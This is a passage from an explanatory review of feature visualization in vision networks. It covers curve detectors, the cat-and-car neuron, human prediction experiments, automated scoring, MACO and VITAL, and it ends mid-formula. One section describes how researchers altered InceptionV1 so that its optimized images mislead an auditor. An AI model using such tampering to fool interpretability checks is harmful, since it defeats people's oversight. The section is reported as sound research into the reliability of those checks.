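"Curve Detectors" (2020) then turned to photographs, concentrating on the neuron 3b:379, which is active in only 11% of cases. The neuron responds most strongly to clear curves and more weakly to flat, broken or slightly rotated ones. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, the paper also examined the neuron's values before the ReLU, and the most negative ones came from curves facing the opposite way.

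Photographs could also mislead. Many of those that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, which could wrongly suggest that the neuron detects clocks. To see which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the layer below by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, and optimized an image to represent the result. They found that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curved edges.

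Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The photographs with high activations were almost all curves, but most photographs that activate the neuron do so weakly. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images would contribute 0.5 to the neuron's average output, and an activation of 10 that occurs once in 50 would contribute 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output.

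Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of this large remainder to labelling errors, because many of the "unrelated" photographs contained faint curves on closer inspection. They may well be right, but they looked for those curves after learning that the neuron had responded, so the closer inspection is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

Drawings allowed more control than photographs. The researchers rendered curves at every angle and over a range of sizes, varied the colours, and gradually rounded sharp corners into arcs. The neuron responded more as the corners became rounder, and colour made little difference. Some plain drawings activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is only an approximate description.

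The last line of evidence came from the network's weights and used no images. Olah and colleagues report that the connections into the curve-detecting neurons show a method for detecting curves, and that later neurons combine these curves into circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to follow that method. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original neurons do.

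The optimized images had suggested the right answer, and the other tests established how far it held. For 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, the dataset examples suggested the answer instead. In tests with drawn curves, the neuron looked like a curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, and a tilted circle explains the responses at all three angles.

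### The cat and car neuron

Unit 4e:55 also received much attention, but researchers drew a different conclusion from it. *Feature Visualization* introduced the unit in 2017, showing dataset examples beside diverse optimized images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such mixtures as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made a neuron that responds to both cats and cars a standard example of polysemanticity. They ruled out "some subtle shared feature" because the optimized images showed whiskers, fur and metal. Polysemantic neurons make it very hard to read an algorithm from a network's weights. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

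In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that 2020 paper, withdrew the interpretation. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its main examples of polysemanticity. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Cammarata describes opening the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spending a few seconds on what "one thing" it might show. He decided that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. He now counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by different objects.

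The new interpretation predicts how the unit responds to things that are neither cats nor cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that V-shaped flames activate the unit and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata has since qualified the claim. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), a 30 October revision states that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

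An invented formula shows how both readings could fit the same pictures. Suppose the unit computes

a = 3v + w + m,

where v measures how V-shaped the image is, w the amount of whiskers and fur, and m the amount of polished metal. A typical cat face has v = 1 and w = 1, and a typical car front has v = 1 and m = 1, so both give an activation of 4. A unit that gives 4 for any cat or car and 0 for everything else would match it on all those pictures. A V-shaped flame separates the two, with an activation of 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

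Optimizing an image for the first unit would still add whiskers or metal, because both raise the activation. Olah and colleagues were therefore right to conclude that those details mattered, but the details could not show that the unit ignored a shape common to all the pictures. The causal argument for optimized images applies to everything in the picture, including an outline that nobody has named.

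Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded that the essay changes much. IBTimes UK reports his objection that it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. If the formula for 4e:55 were v + 3w + 3m instead, flames would still activate the unit, but most of its response to a cat would come from the whiskers and fur. "V detector" would then be a poor summary, even though every cat, car and flame fits it. A list of V-shaped things that activate the unit can't distinguish the two formulas, but tests with drawn shapes like those in the curve study could, using a bare V, the same V with fur, and fur on a rounded outline. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's further worry that explaining part of what a neuron does never guarantees a full understanding of it.

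The V may turn out to be only part of the answer, but researchers overlooked it for nine years despite having both optimized images and dataset examples. For the dog-fur unit described earlier, they had looked for what stayed the same across the diverse images, but for 4e:55 they listed what changed. The diversity term may have encouraged this. Because it ignores position, it rewards replacing fur with metal more directly than altering the overall outline. The dataset examples made the same mistake easy, since people looking at photographs of cats and cars think first of cats and cars. A list of the strongest examples also leaves out the rounded shapes that inhibit the unit. The curve study's method would have revealed them, because it examined negative values as well.

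The case therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images, because people made the error when they put the pictures into words. Cammarata now handles such cases by asking how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't name groups of objects, a question that applies to either kind of image.

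## Which images help people predict a unit, 2020 to 2024

Researchers had mostly judged optimized images by whether they seemed to make sense. In 2020, a group based in Tübingen, Germany, began testing how well the images helped people predict a unit's response to a photograph. Optimized images had no reliable advantage over dataset examples in any of the group's comparisons, and they did clearly worse in most of them.

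### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran their experiments on InceptionV1, the network that researchers had studied most closely with optimized images. In the standard version of each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated a channel very strongly, and the other showed nine that pushed its activation as low as possible. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, also activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each choice.

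The optimized references came from the procedure in *Feature Visualization*, with its published settings and diversity term. The natural references came from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural references only as a baseline and were surprised by how well they did.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images (±4, two standard errors) and 92% of the time with photographs (±2). Without any reference images, they were close to chance. The optimized images therefore helped a good deal, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. Participants also took 3.7 seconds longer on average to answer correctly with optimized images, and were less confident in those answers.

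The second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many reference images each participant saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% (±5) for an optimized image and 73% (±4) for a photograph. With nine images from each extreme, it was 72% (±4) for optimized images and 91% (±3) for photographs. Seeing more images added 18 points for photographs but only about 7 for optimized images. One photograph of a dog on a lawn is consistent with many explanations of what the unit responds to, and eight more photographs rule out most of them. The diversity term was meant to give optimized images similar variety, but it seems to have worked less well.

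Borowski and colleagues suspected that the diversity term and the untuned settings had spoiled some of the images. One early channel seemed to separate horizontal stripes from vertical ones. This was obvious in the photographs, but in the optimized images the lines ran in seemingly random directions. (Participants still did about equally well on that channel with either kind.)

People may need practice to read optimized images, but the groups in this study were too small to show whether it helps. The 13 participants with no background in the field did about as well as the 10 experts, not all of whom had worked with optimized images. Among the experts, more experience was associated with lower accuracy on optimized images in the first experiment and higher accuracy in the second.

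Another worry was that published examples were unusually clear. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment had been picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the overview in *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was significant only when both kinds of reference image were pooled. Participants did better with photographs than with optimized images on the hand-picked channels too.

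Optimized images also activate a channel about ten times as strongly as the best photographs, so they might mislead people simply by being too extreme. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization as soon as an image matched the photographs' activation, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable. At least this version of the method therefore needs higher activations to produce recognizable images.

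### Covering part of a photograph

Participants can answer correctly on this test with a wrong theory of the unit. The unit in the worked example responds to balls and ignores grass. If every ball in the dataset lies on grass, a participant who sees nine photographs of balls on lawns might conclude that the unit detects grass. That participant would still answer correctly if the two choices were another ball on a lawn and a parked car. The 2017 argument for optimized images was that they separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them, but participants don't have to make that distinction to choose correctly here.

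Borowski and colleagues argued that natural images are the right test because people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict a unit's response to more photographs of the same kind, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how the unit will respond when the grass usually present in those photographs is missing.

After reviewers and audiences asked about causes, the group designed its next experiment to address the question. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it kept the activation as high as possible. Participants had to say which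 copy activated the unit more. For the ball unit, hiding the ball lowers the activation from 1.41 to 0, while hiding the grass leaves it at 1.41, so someone who believes the unit responds to grass now picks the wrong copy.

The researchers tested 18 channels of InceptionV1 with 250 online workers, divided equally into five groups. One group saw nine optimized images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four optimized images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit. The last group saw no reference images.

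Accuracy was 68% (±4) with optimized images, between 66% and 67% in the three conditions with photographs, and 60% (±3) without reference images. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. The margins are wide enough that either kind of image could have a true advantage of about five points, but a large causal advantage for optimized images would not fit the data.

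None of the reference images helped much. People with no references beat chance because they could guess that the main object in a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

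The test was also coarse, because each patch was 90 pixels wide (40% of the image's width) and the two patches could overlap. A patch that size can hide a dog's head but can't hide the snout without the eyes, which is the sort of distinction optimized images were supposed to reveal. People tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effects on the unit. A finer test might therefore show a difference that this one missed, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest trying more complex interventions.

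They also repeated the original experiment online, with 260 people and nine of the original channels. Accuracy was 65% (±3) with optimized images and 84% (±3) with photographs, so the earlier result held beyond the ten people tested in the laboratory.

| Task and participants | Optimized images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 people | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
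| Two photographs, 23 people, nine references from each extreme | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two photographs, 23 people, one reference | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Two photographs, 260 people online | 65% | 84% | not tested |
| Two patches on one photograph, 250 people online | 68% | 66–67% (including the mixed and blurred sets) | 60% |

The photographs' lead in the original task may have come partly from how easy it is to compare one photograph with another. The right answer in that task is a photograph that often looks like the reference photographs, so a person can succeed by matching colours and shapes without any theory of the unit. Matching a photograph to an optimized image is harder because the two look so different in style. In the patch task, where the lead disappeared (last row), both choices are copies of the same photograph, so overall resemblance doesn't help. But the patch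 task was also so hard that it left less room for a gap, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies had used only InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original two-photograph task to nine networks, mainly to test whether larger or newer ones are easier to interpret. They might be, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units, so each unit may have to respond to fewer things.

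The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers sampled 84 units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people took part.

Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, from 2014, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Individual units were no more predictable in networks with more weights or more training data.

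The study also compared the two kinds of reference on seven of the networks, and photographs did better on all seven. The researchers left out the two vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The existing method of optimizing images for transformers added so much random noise that it amounted to a random search, and without the noise the images were unintelligible.

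InceptionV1 was a favourable case for optimized images because researchers had tuned the procedure on it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the same settings worked badly on other networks, and that the best settings could differ even between two units in one layer, so they tuned the procedure for every unit. They ran the optimization until it stopped making progress, and searched for the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. This answers much of the objection that earlier studies used poor settings.

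One of the seven networks was a robust ResNet-50, whose training included adversarial examples. Such networks should have fewer of the directions that produce noisy patterns. People did substantially better with its optimized images than with the ordinary ResNet-50's, though photographs still helped far more. The improvement suggests that noise accounts for some of the gap between optimized images and photographs.

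For almost all networks, people who had seen photographs were right more often when they felt sure, but with optimized images this was true of two networks at most. A researcher who feels certain of what an optimized image means may therefore have little reason to be, although these participants were online workers who saw each unit only briefly.

The early experiments had used test photographs from the very ends of the activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with less extreme ones to see how much this mattered. For two networks, they drew the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and 85th. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, yet accuracy with photographs as references fell sharply. The researchers tried optimized images as references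 only on the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy there fell close to chance when the test photographs were less extreme.

So the extreme test photographs had made both methods look better than they were, and without them performance fell at least as much for optimized images as for dataset examples. The drop also shows a weakness in the usual list of top examples, because the reference images in these experiments always came from the very end of the activation range and people learned little from them about images just below it. The curve study had the same problem. Researchers can easily fix this for dataset examples by adding photographs that activate the unit less, but when Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early, they did not get readable pictures.

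The study also compares the computing time each method needs. Making optimized images for 100 units of one network took 25 graphics processors about 12 hours, or three processor-hours per unit, and ConvNeXt took twice as long. Part of this time was spent searching for good settings. Finding the photographs took one pass over ImageNet's training set, which the researchers estimate at no more than four processor-hours per network, and the same pass can cover any number of units.

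All of these experiments used versions of the 2017 procedure. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a newer one, MACO. Both procedures work on the waves that make up a picture, but MACO fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only its phase, which determines where the crests fall. This prevents the optimizer from adding too much fine detail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that MACO produces significantly better images than the older procedure and works on large modern networks. It attributes the limited adoption of feature visualization to the older procedure's reliance on tricks and its trouble with deeper networks. The Tübingen group did not test MACO, so its experiments don't show how MACO's images compare with photographs.

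### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 for 767 units, and by its own estimate, testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human participants with a program. The program compares each of the two test photographs with the nine references, using a standard measure of visual similarity, and picks the photograph with the closest match. Its choices agreed fairly well with people's in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and less well in later ones.

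Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better measure of similarity, DreamSim, whose developers had trained it to match human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a test photograph q to a set of references E. The program first computes how much more q resembles the strongly activating references E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻:

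Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the photograph that really does activate the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to a small sample of the human results. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. The difference is 0.4, so p is above one half. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

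Across the units in the 2023 study, this score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because each unit had about 30 human answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick untested units from two networks, taking the 42 it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each. New participants did best on the units rated easy and worst on those rated hard, with randomly chosen units in between.

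With no participants to pay, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. InceptionV1 scored highest. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a first look at sparse autoencoders, the researchers found no systematic difference in score between the autoencoders' features and the units of the original layer.

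The program only measures how closely images resemble one another, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. This supports the suspicion that people, too, solve the task largely by matching pictures. A high score means only that a unit's top photographs look like one another and unlike its bottom ones. A ResNet-50 already scored well above chance before any training, when its units seemed to respond mostly to colour. The score peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined as the network became more accurate. A unit could easily get a low score if it detects one simple property across very different objects, as Cammarata now believes unit 4e:55 does with its V shape.

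The automated studies also provide no new evidence that photographs are better than optimized images. Klindt and colleagues used photographs because optimized images had done worse in the experiments with people, and the 2024 study made the same choice for its main analyses. In this line of work, then, the human experiments directly caused researchers to drop optimized images, for reasons unrelated to text.

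### Why not use photographs alone?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who often worked with optimized images, used these results to question the need for them. *Feature Visualization* had checked its reading of unit 4e:55, the cat and car neuron, against photographs. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't start with photographs if they were good enough to check the answer. Borowski and colleagues had found that people did better with photographs than with optimized images.

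Casper also complained that the published images were much easier to describe than typical ones, and gave examples from a deep layer of another network on OpenAI Microscope. The results for hand-picked channels suggest that selection made little difference to accuracy on InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about deeper networks, where the procedure worked less well.

A reader replied that *Feature Visualization* had already answered the question. It showed units that had similar top photographs but responded to different aspects of them, as their optimized images revealed. Casper accepted that optimized images could add something, and had never heard anyone claim they were simply better than photographs. Casper still wanted tests on actual tasks rather than arguments from examples.

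The patch experiment came closest to testing the claim that optimized images are a useful supplement to photographs. People who saw five photographs and four optimized images did no better than people who saw nine photographs or nine optimized images. But the total was fixed at nine, so each optimized image replaced a photograph. Researchers who use both would normally add optimized images to a full set of photographs. Borowski and colleagues had proposed trying the combination in the original task, but the later studies of that task did not combine the two kinds.

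Optimized images and photographs probably help people predict partly different units. In the first experiment, on the channel that was hardest with optimized images, four of ten people answered correctly with those images and nine of ten with photographs. On the channel that was hardest with photographs, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is very few, and these were the most extreme of 45 cases, but the larger 2023 study found the same tendency. A unit that was easy with photographs was only somewhat more likely to be easy with optimized images, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.46 depending on the network. Noise in the scores would also lower these correlations.

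A better test of the 2017 argument would use test images that break up the usual correlations, such as a ball on a tiled floor beside an empty lawn. All the experiments used ordinary photographs or photographs with a patch on them, so they mainly show which references help people with images much like the references. They also treat the unit as a black box, so they can't show whether an optimized image activates it through the same internal paths as a photograph.

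Casper's reading of 4e:55 illustrates what an optimized image can contribute. Casper remarked in an aside that the supposed car hoods in the picture looked more like pool tables. Three years later, pool tables were among the things reported to activate the unit. One lucky guess is weak evidence, but it came from an optimized image, and checking it required only a photograph of a pool table.

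## Whether optimized images show what a network does on real images, 2023 to 2025

People may fail to predict a unit's responses from its optimized image because the image is hard to read, even if it accurately shows what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore examined what happens inside a network when it processes such an image. Three of them, Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, had also worked on the prediction experiments in Tübingen. *Don't trust your eyes* calls a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the image it produces for a unit without changing what the unit does on the data that matter.

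### Networks altered to mislead

To show that this is possible, Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that its optimized images no longer matched its behaviour on photographs. They added a small network to detect optimized images, which is easy because optimization starts from noise and the picture doesn't look like a photograph at any step. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, and its output controlled which response an altered unit passed on. For example, a unit could pass on the response of the network's feather unit for photographs but that of the donut unit for optimized images, so gradient ascent drew a donut.

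The researchers added a switch for every unit in the last layer and shuffled all the optimized images among the classes. With a small change to the method, they could make a unit's optimized image show the *Mona Lisa*. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a way to do this without a detector. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added a component that stays at zero over the range that photographs reach and takes over above it. This change made the optimized images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

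The fine pattern in the worked example has a similar effect, though nobody put it there to deceive. It dominates the best input but appears in no photograph. In each case the optimized image correctly shows what the unit computes on that image but is a poor guide to what the unit does on photographs.

Deliberate tampering matters mainly to an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become a realistic threat, and they expect anyone who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. Dataset examples would not protect the auditor either, because an extra component that started at a lower activation would change the unit's top photographs too.

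### Comparing the paths inside the network

A network that no one has tampered with might have the same problem. If an optimized image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the last as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output units of an unaltered InceptionV1, because training determines which class each output unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 procedure, and recorded the activations in every layer.

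To compare two images in a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each image and computed the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Write s_opt for the average correlation between a class's optimized images and its photographs, s_same for photographs of the same class, and s_diff for photographs of different classes. The layer's score is then

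(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means that an optimized cat is as similar to a photographed cat as another photographed cat is, and a score of 0 means that it is only as similar as a photographed aeroplane is. If the correlations with a photographed cat were 0.22 for the optimized cat, 0.40 for another photographed cat and 0.20 for a photographed aeroplane, the score would be (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20), or 0.1.

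The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but argue that it should resemble them in the middle and later layers, which respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. They conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

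A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might take a different path through the network, so the researchers measured how similar same-class photographs are to one another in two other collections, one of which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, those photographs were still much more similar to one another than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, which means an ordinary change of dataset can't account for the result.

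Part of the gap may arise because optimized images are supposed to leave out things that merely appear alongside what a unit responds to. A ball on a blank background lacks the activations that grass produces in photographs of balls on lawns, so even an image that perfectly isolated the cause of a unit's response would score below 1. But it should still activate the units that respond to balls, and so score well above 0. The test covered only one network, one way of making the images, and output units, so it doesn't show whether the images for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are much closer to the input, have the same problem.

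Dataset examples always pass this check because they are natural images, but passing doesn't establish that they show what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on images in which cows always stand on grass. If a unit responds to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass without showing that the cow is irrelevant.

### What the best input can guarantee

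A better optimizer might produce images that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits that apply even to a perfect optimizer. In their setting, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that turns the image into an activation between 0 and 1. Visualization supplies the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. The user may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for a new image.

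The user can ignore the visualizations and always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no prediction rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization, and on some image the rule's prediction for f′ is wrong by at least half the range. A companion theorem is that no rule is even guaranteed to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

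A one-pixel image illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when the pixel is black (x = 0) and 1 when it is white (x = 1). The activation could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1. In another unit, it could rise steadily from the start, reach 1 at x = 0.5, and stay there. Both units have the same extremes, but for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A user who has seen only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5.

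Both units' activations rise or stay level as the pixel gets brighter, and both graphs are made of straight segments, so knowing that a unit has these properties would not have helped tell the two apart. A neural network can compute either function, and training on suitable data could have produced either one, so knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either.

| What the user knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee for a new image |
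|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| Brightening pixels only ever raises its activation, or only ever lowers it | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its activation can change only at a limited rate | Which extreme is closer, if the limit is low enough |
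| It is a weighted sum of two or more pixels, plus a constant | Nothing better than the midpoint in some cases |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel, plus a constant | The exact activation |
| It is constant | The exact activation |

The row on weighted sums of several pixels differs from the worked example, where optimization fully revealed the weighted sum, because the two limit the input differently. The example limits the length of the whole input. Its best input was (0.37, 0, 0.93), with an activation of 5.39, and multiplying the two gives back the weights (2, 0, 5). When each pixel is instead limited to values between 0 and 1, the best image shows only whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the activation. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could restore the missing information.

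But visualization comes with a guarantee only if the user already knows most of what it was supposed to reveal. The calculation in the worked example relies on knowing beforehand that the unit is a weighted sum. A unit that responded only to that one picture could have the same best input and the same activation, so without that knowledge, the two results don't show how the unit responds to other images.

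These worst-case results show that a misleading twin exists for nearly every unit, but not that training tends to produce such twins, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open question. The theorems are also compatible with the prediction experiments, in which people who saw optimized images did better than chance. A person's way of reading the images may work for the units in one network, but nothing guarantees that it will work for those in another.

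The theorems' argument also applies to a short list of dataset examples, so it is no reason to prefer them to optimized images. Two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and respond quite differently to an eleventh. Of the paper's three parts, only the comparison of internal paths favours dataset examples.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for forming hypotheses about a unit and other methods, including dataset examples, for testing them. *Curve Detectors* had taken much the same approach. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest building networks that are simpler to visualize, and offer some preliminary evidence that this might help. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimization (a correlation of −0.36). A measure based on the whole path showed no such relationship.

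### Fixing the strength of each wave

A better optimizer can bring optimized images closer to real ones, though it cannot get around the theorems. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced MACO, traced the 2017 procedure's failure on deep networks to too much fine detail. The researchers optimized images for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found that, on average, the fine waves that make up this detail had much more energy than in ImageNet photographs. The 2017 procedure slows the growth of these waves, but they can still build up over many steps.

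MACO makes this impossible. It writes each wave as a complex number re^(iφ), with strength r and phase φ, sets every r to its average over natural photographs, and adjusts only the phases. If x(φ) is the resulting image, it solves

maximize the average of a(τ(x(φ))) over all phases φ,

where τ stands for a random crop and some random noise. These two transformations replace the ten or more that the older procedure used.

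Changing only the phases can change a picture a great deal. For example, if the brightness along a row of pixels follows sin t + ⅓ sin 3t, the row has a broad bright band with steep edges. Shifting the finer wave by half its period, while keeping both waves at the same strength, gives sin t − ⅓ sin 3t, which has a single narrow peak in the same place. The researchers left the phases free because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

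Other classifiers recognized MACO's images far more often than the older kind. For example, when the images were optimized on one version of ResNet, VGG16 recognized the intended class in 90% of MACO's images and 20% of the older ones. The researchers also repeated the patch experiment of Zimmermann and colleagues with 174 people and three networks. People who had seen MACO's images chose the right copy significantly more often than people who had seen the older images, which gave no significant advantage over seeing none. No group saw photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO's images help people as much as dataset examples do.

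Making an image look natural partly conflicts with making it activate the unit strongly. Removing the random crops and the noise raised the images' score on their target class from about 5 to 11.7, but made them less like natural images on both measures of realism. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts brain activity. For a region that responds to faces, the image with the clearest face was not the one with the highest activation.

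The MACO paper warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, such as the fine pattern in the worked example, an accurate image of the unit may also have to look unnatural.

### Starting from photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with distribution matching. It adjusts a new image until the activations it produces in several layers have nearly the same distribution as those produced by 50 reference images. For an output unit, the references are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

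For each channel, VITAL sorts the new image's activations at all positions from lowest to highest, does the same for every reference image, and averages the references' sorted lists. It then penalizes the squared difference between values of equal rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 7, 0, 8 and 9 at four positions of the new image, and the averaged list is 0, 1, 2, 9. The targets for the four positions are then 1, 0, 2 and 9, and the average penalty is (36 + 0 + 36 + 0)/4 = 18. Because the new image has the pattern in three places and the references have it in only one, optimization removes two of the copies, and the remaining one can be anywhere. This suppresses the repetition typical of older optimized images.

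Photographs also contain things that don't matter to the unit. The top patches for a unit that responds to birds' beaks may be full of grass, and matching all the activations would bring the grass into the optimized image. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Görgün and colleagues left this weighting out of their standard images for output units. When they tried it on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and its colour. They describe a trade-off, since people recognize a whole mushroom more easily even if the network mostly uses the cap.

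In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, and how well pictures of hidden units matched photographs that activate those units. VITAL's pictures received roughly ten times as many high ratings as the alternatives, which included MACO. Participants also described pictures in their own words without any hint, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures came much closer to the true class. The ratings for hidden units are weak evidence of accuracy, because VITAL builds its pictures to resemble the same kind of photographs.

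A smaller study used the patch task to test prediction, with 42 people, four output units and nine hidden units. For hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older procedure. For output units, the figures were 100%, 93% and 90%. The older procedure had reached 68% in the original patch experiment, so these trials were probably easier. Neither this study nor the MACO study compared the optimized images with photographs.

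That comparison matters even more for VITAL, because its users have already collected the photographs. VITAL's pictures also depend on which photographs they use. Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference photographs and had a separate model, CLIP, name the class in each resulting picture. CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, although the network under study had not changed. The 2017 argument was that everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the unit's activation, but a detail in a VITAL picture may be there because the reference photographs contain it. VITAL works more like a way to condense dataset examples into one picture, with some irrelevant parts removed.

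Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, bring the two approaches together more formally. They argue that optimization tends to leave the range of natural images, and that corpus search depends too much on where one cuts off the list of top examples. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images. They look for a new distribution q whose average activation reaches a chosen level and that otherwise stays as close as possible to p (by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The solution is

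q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(β a(x)),

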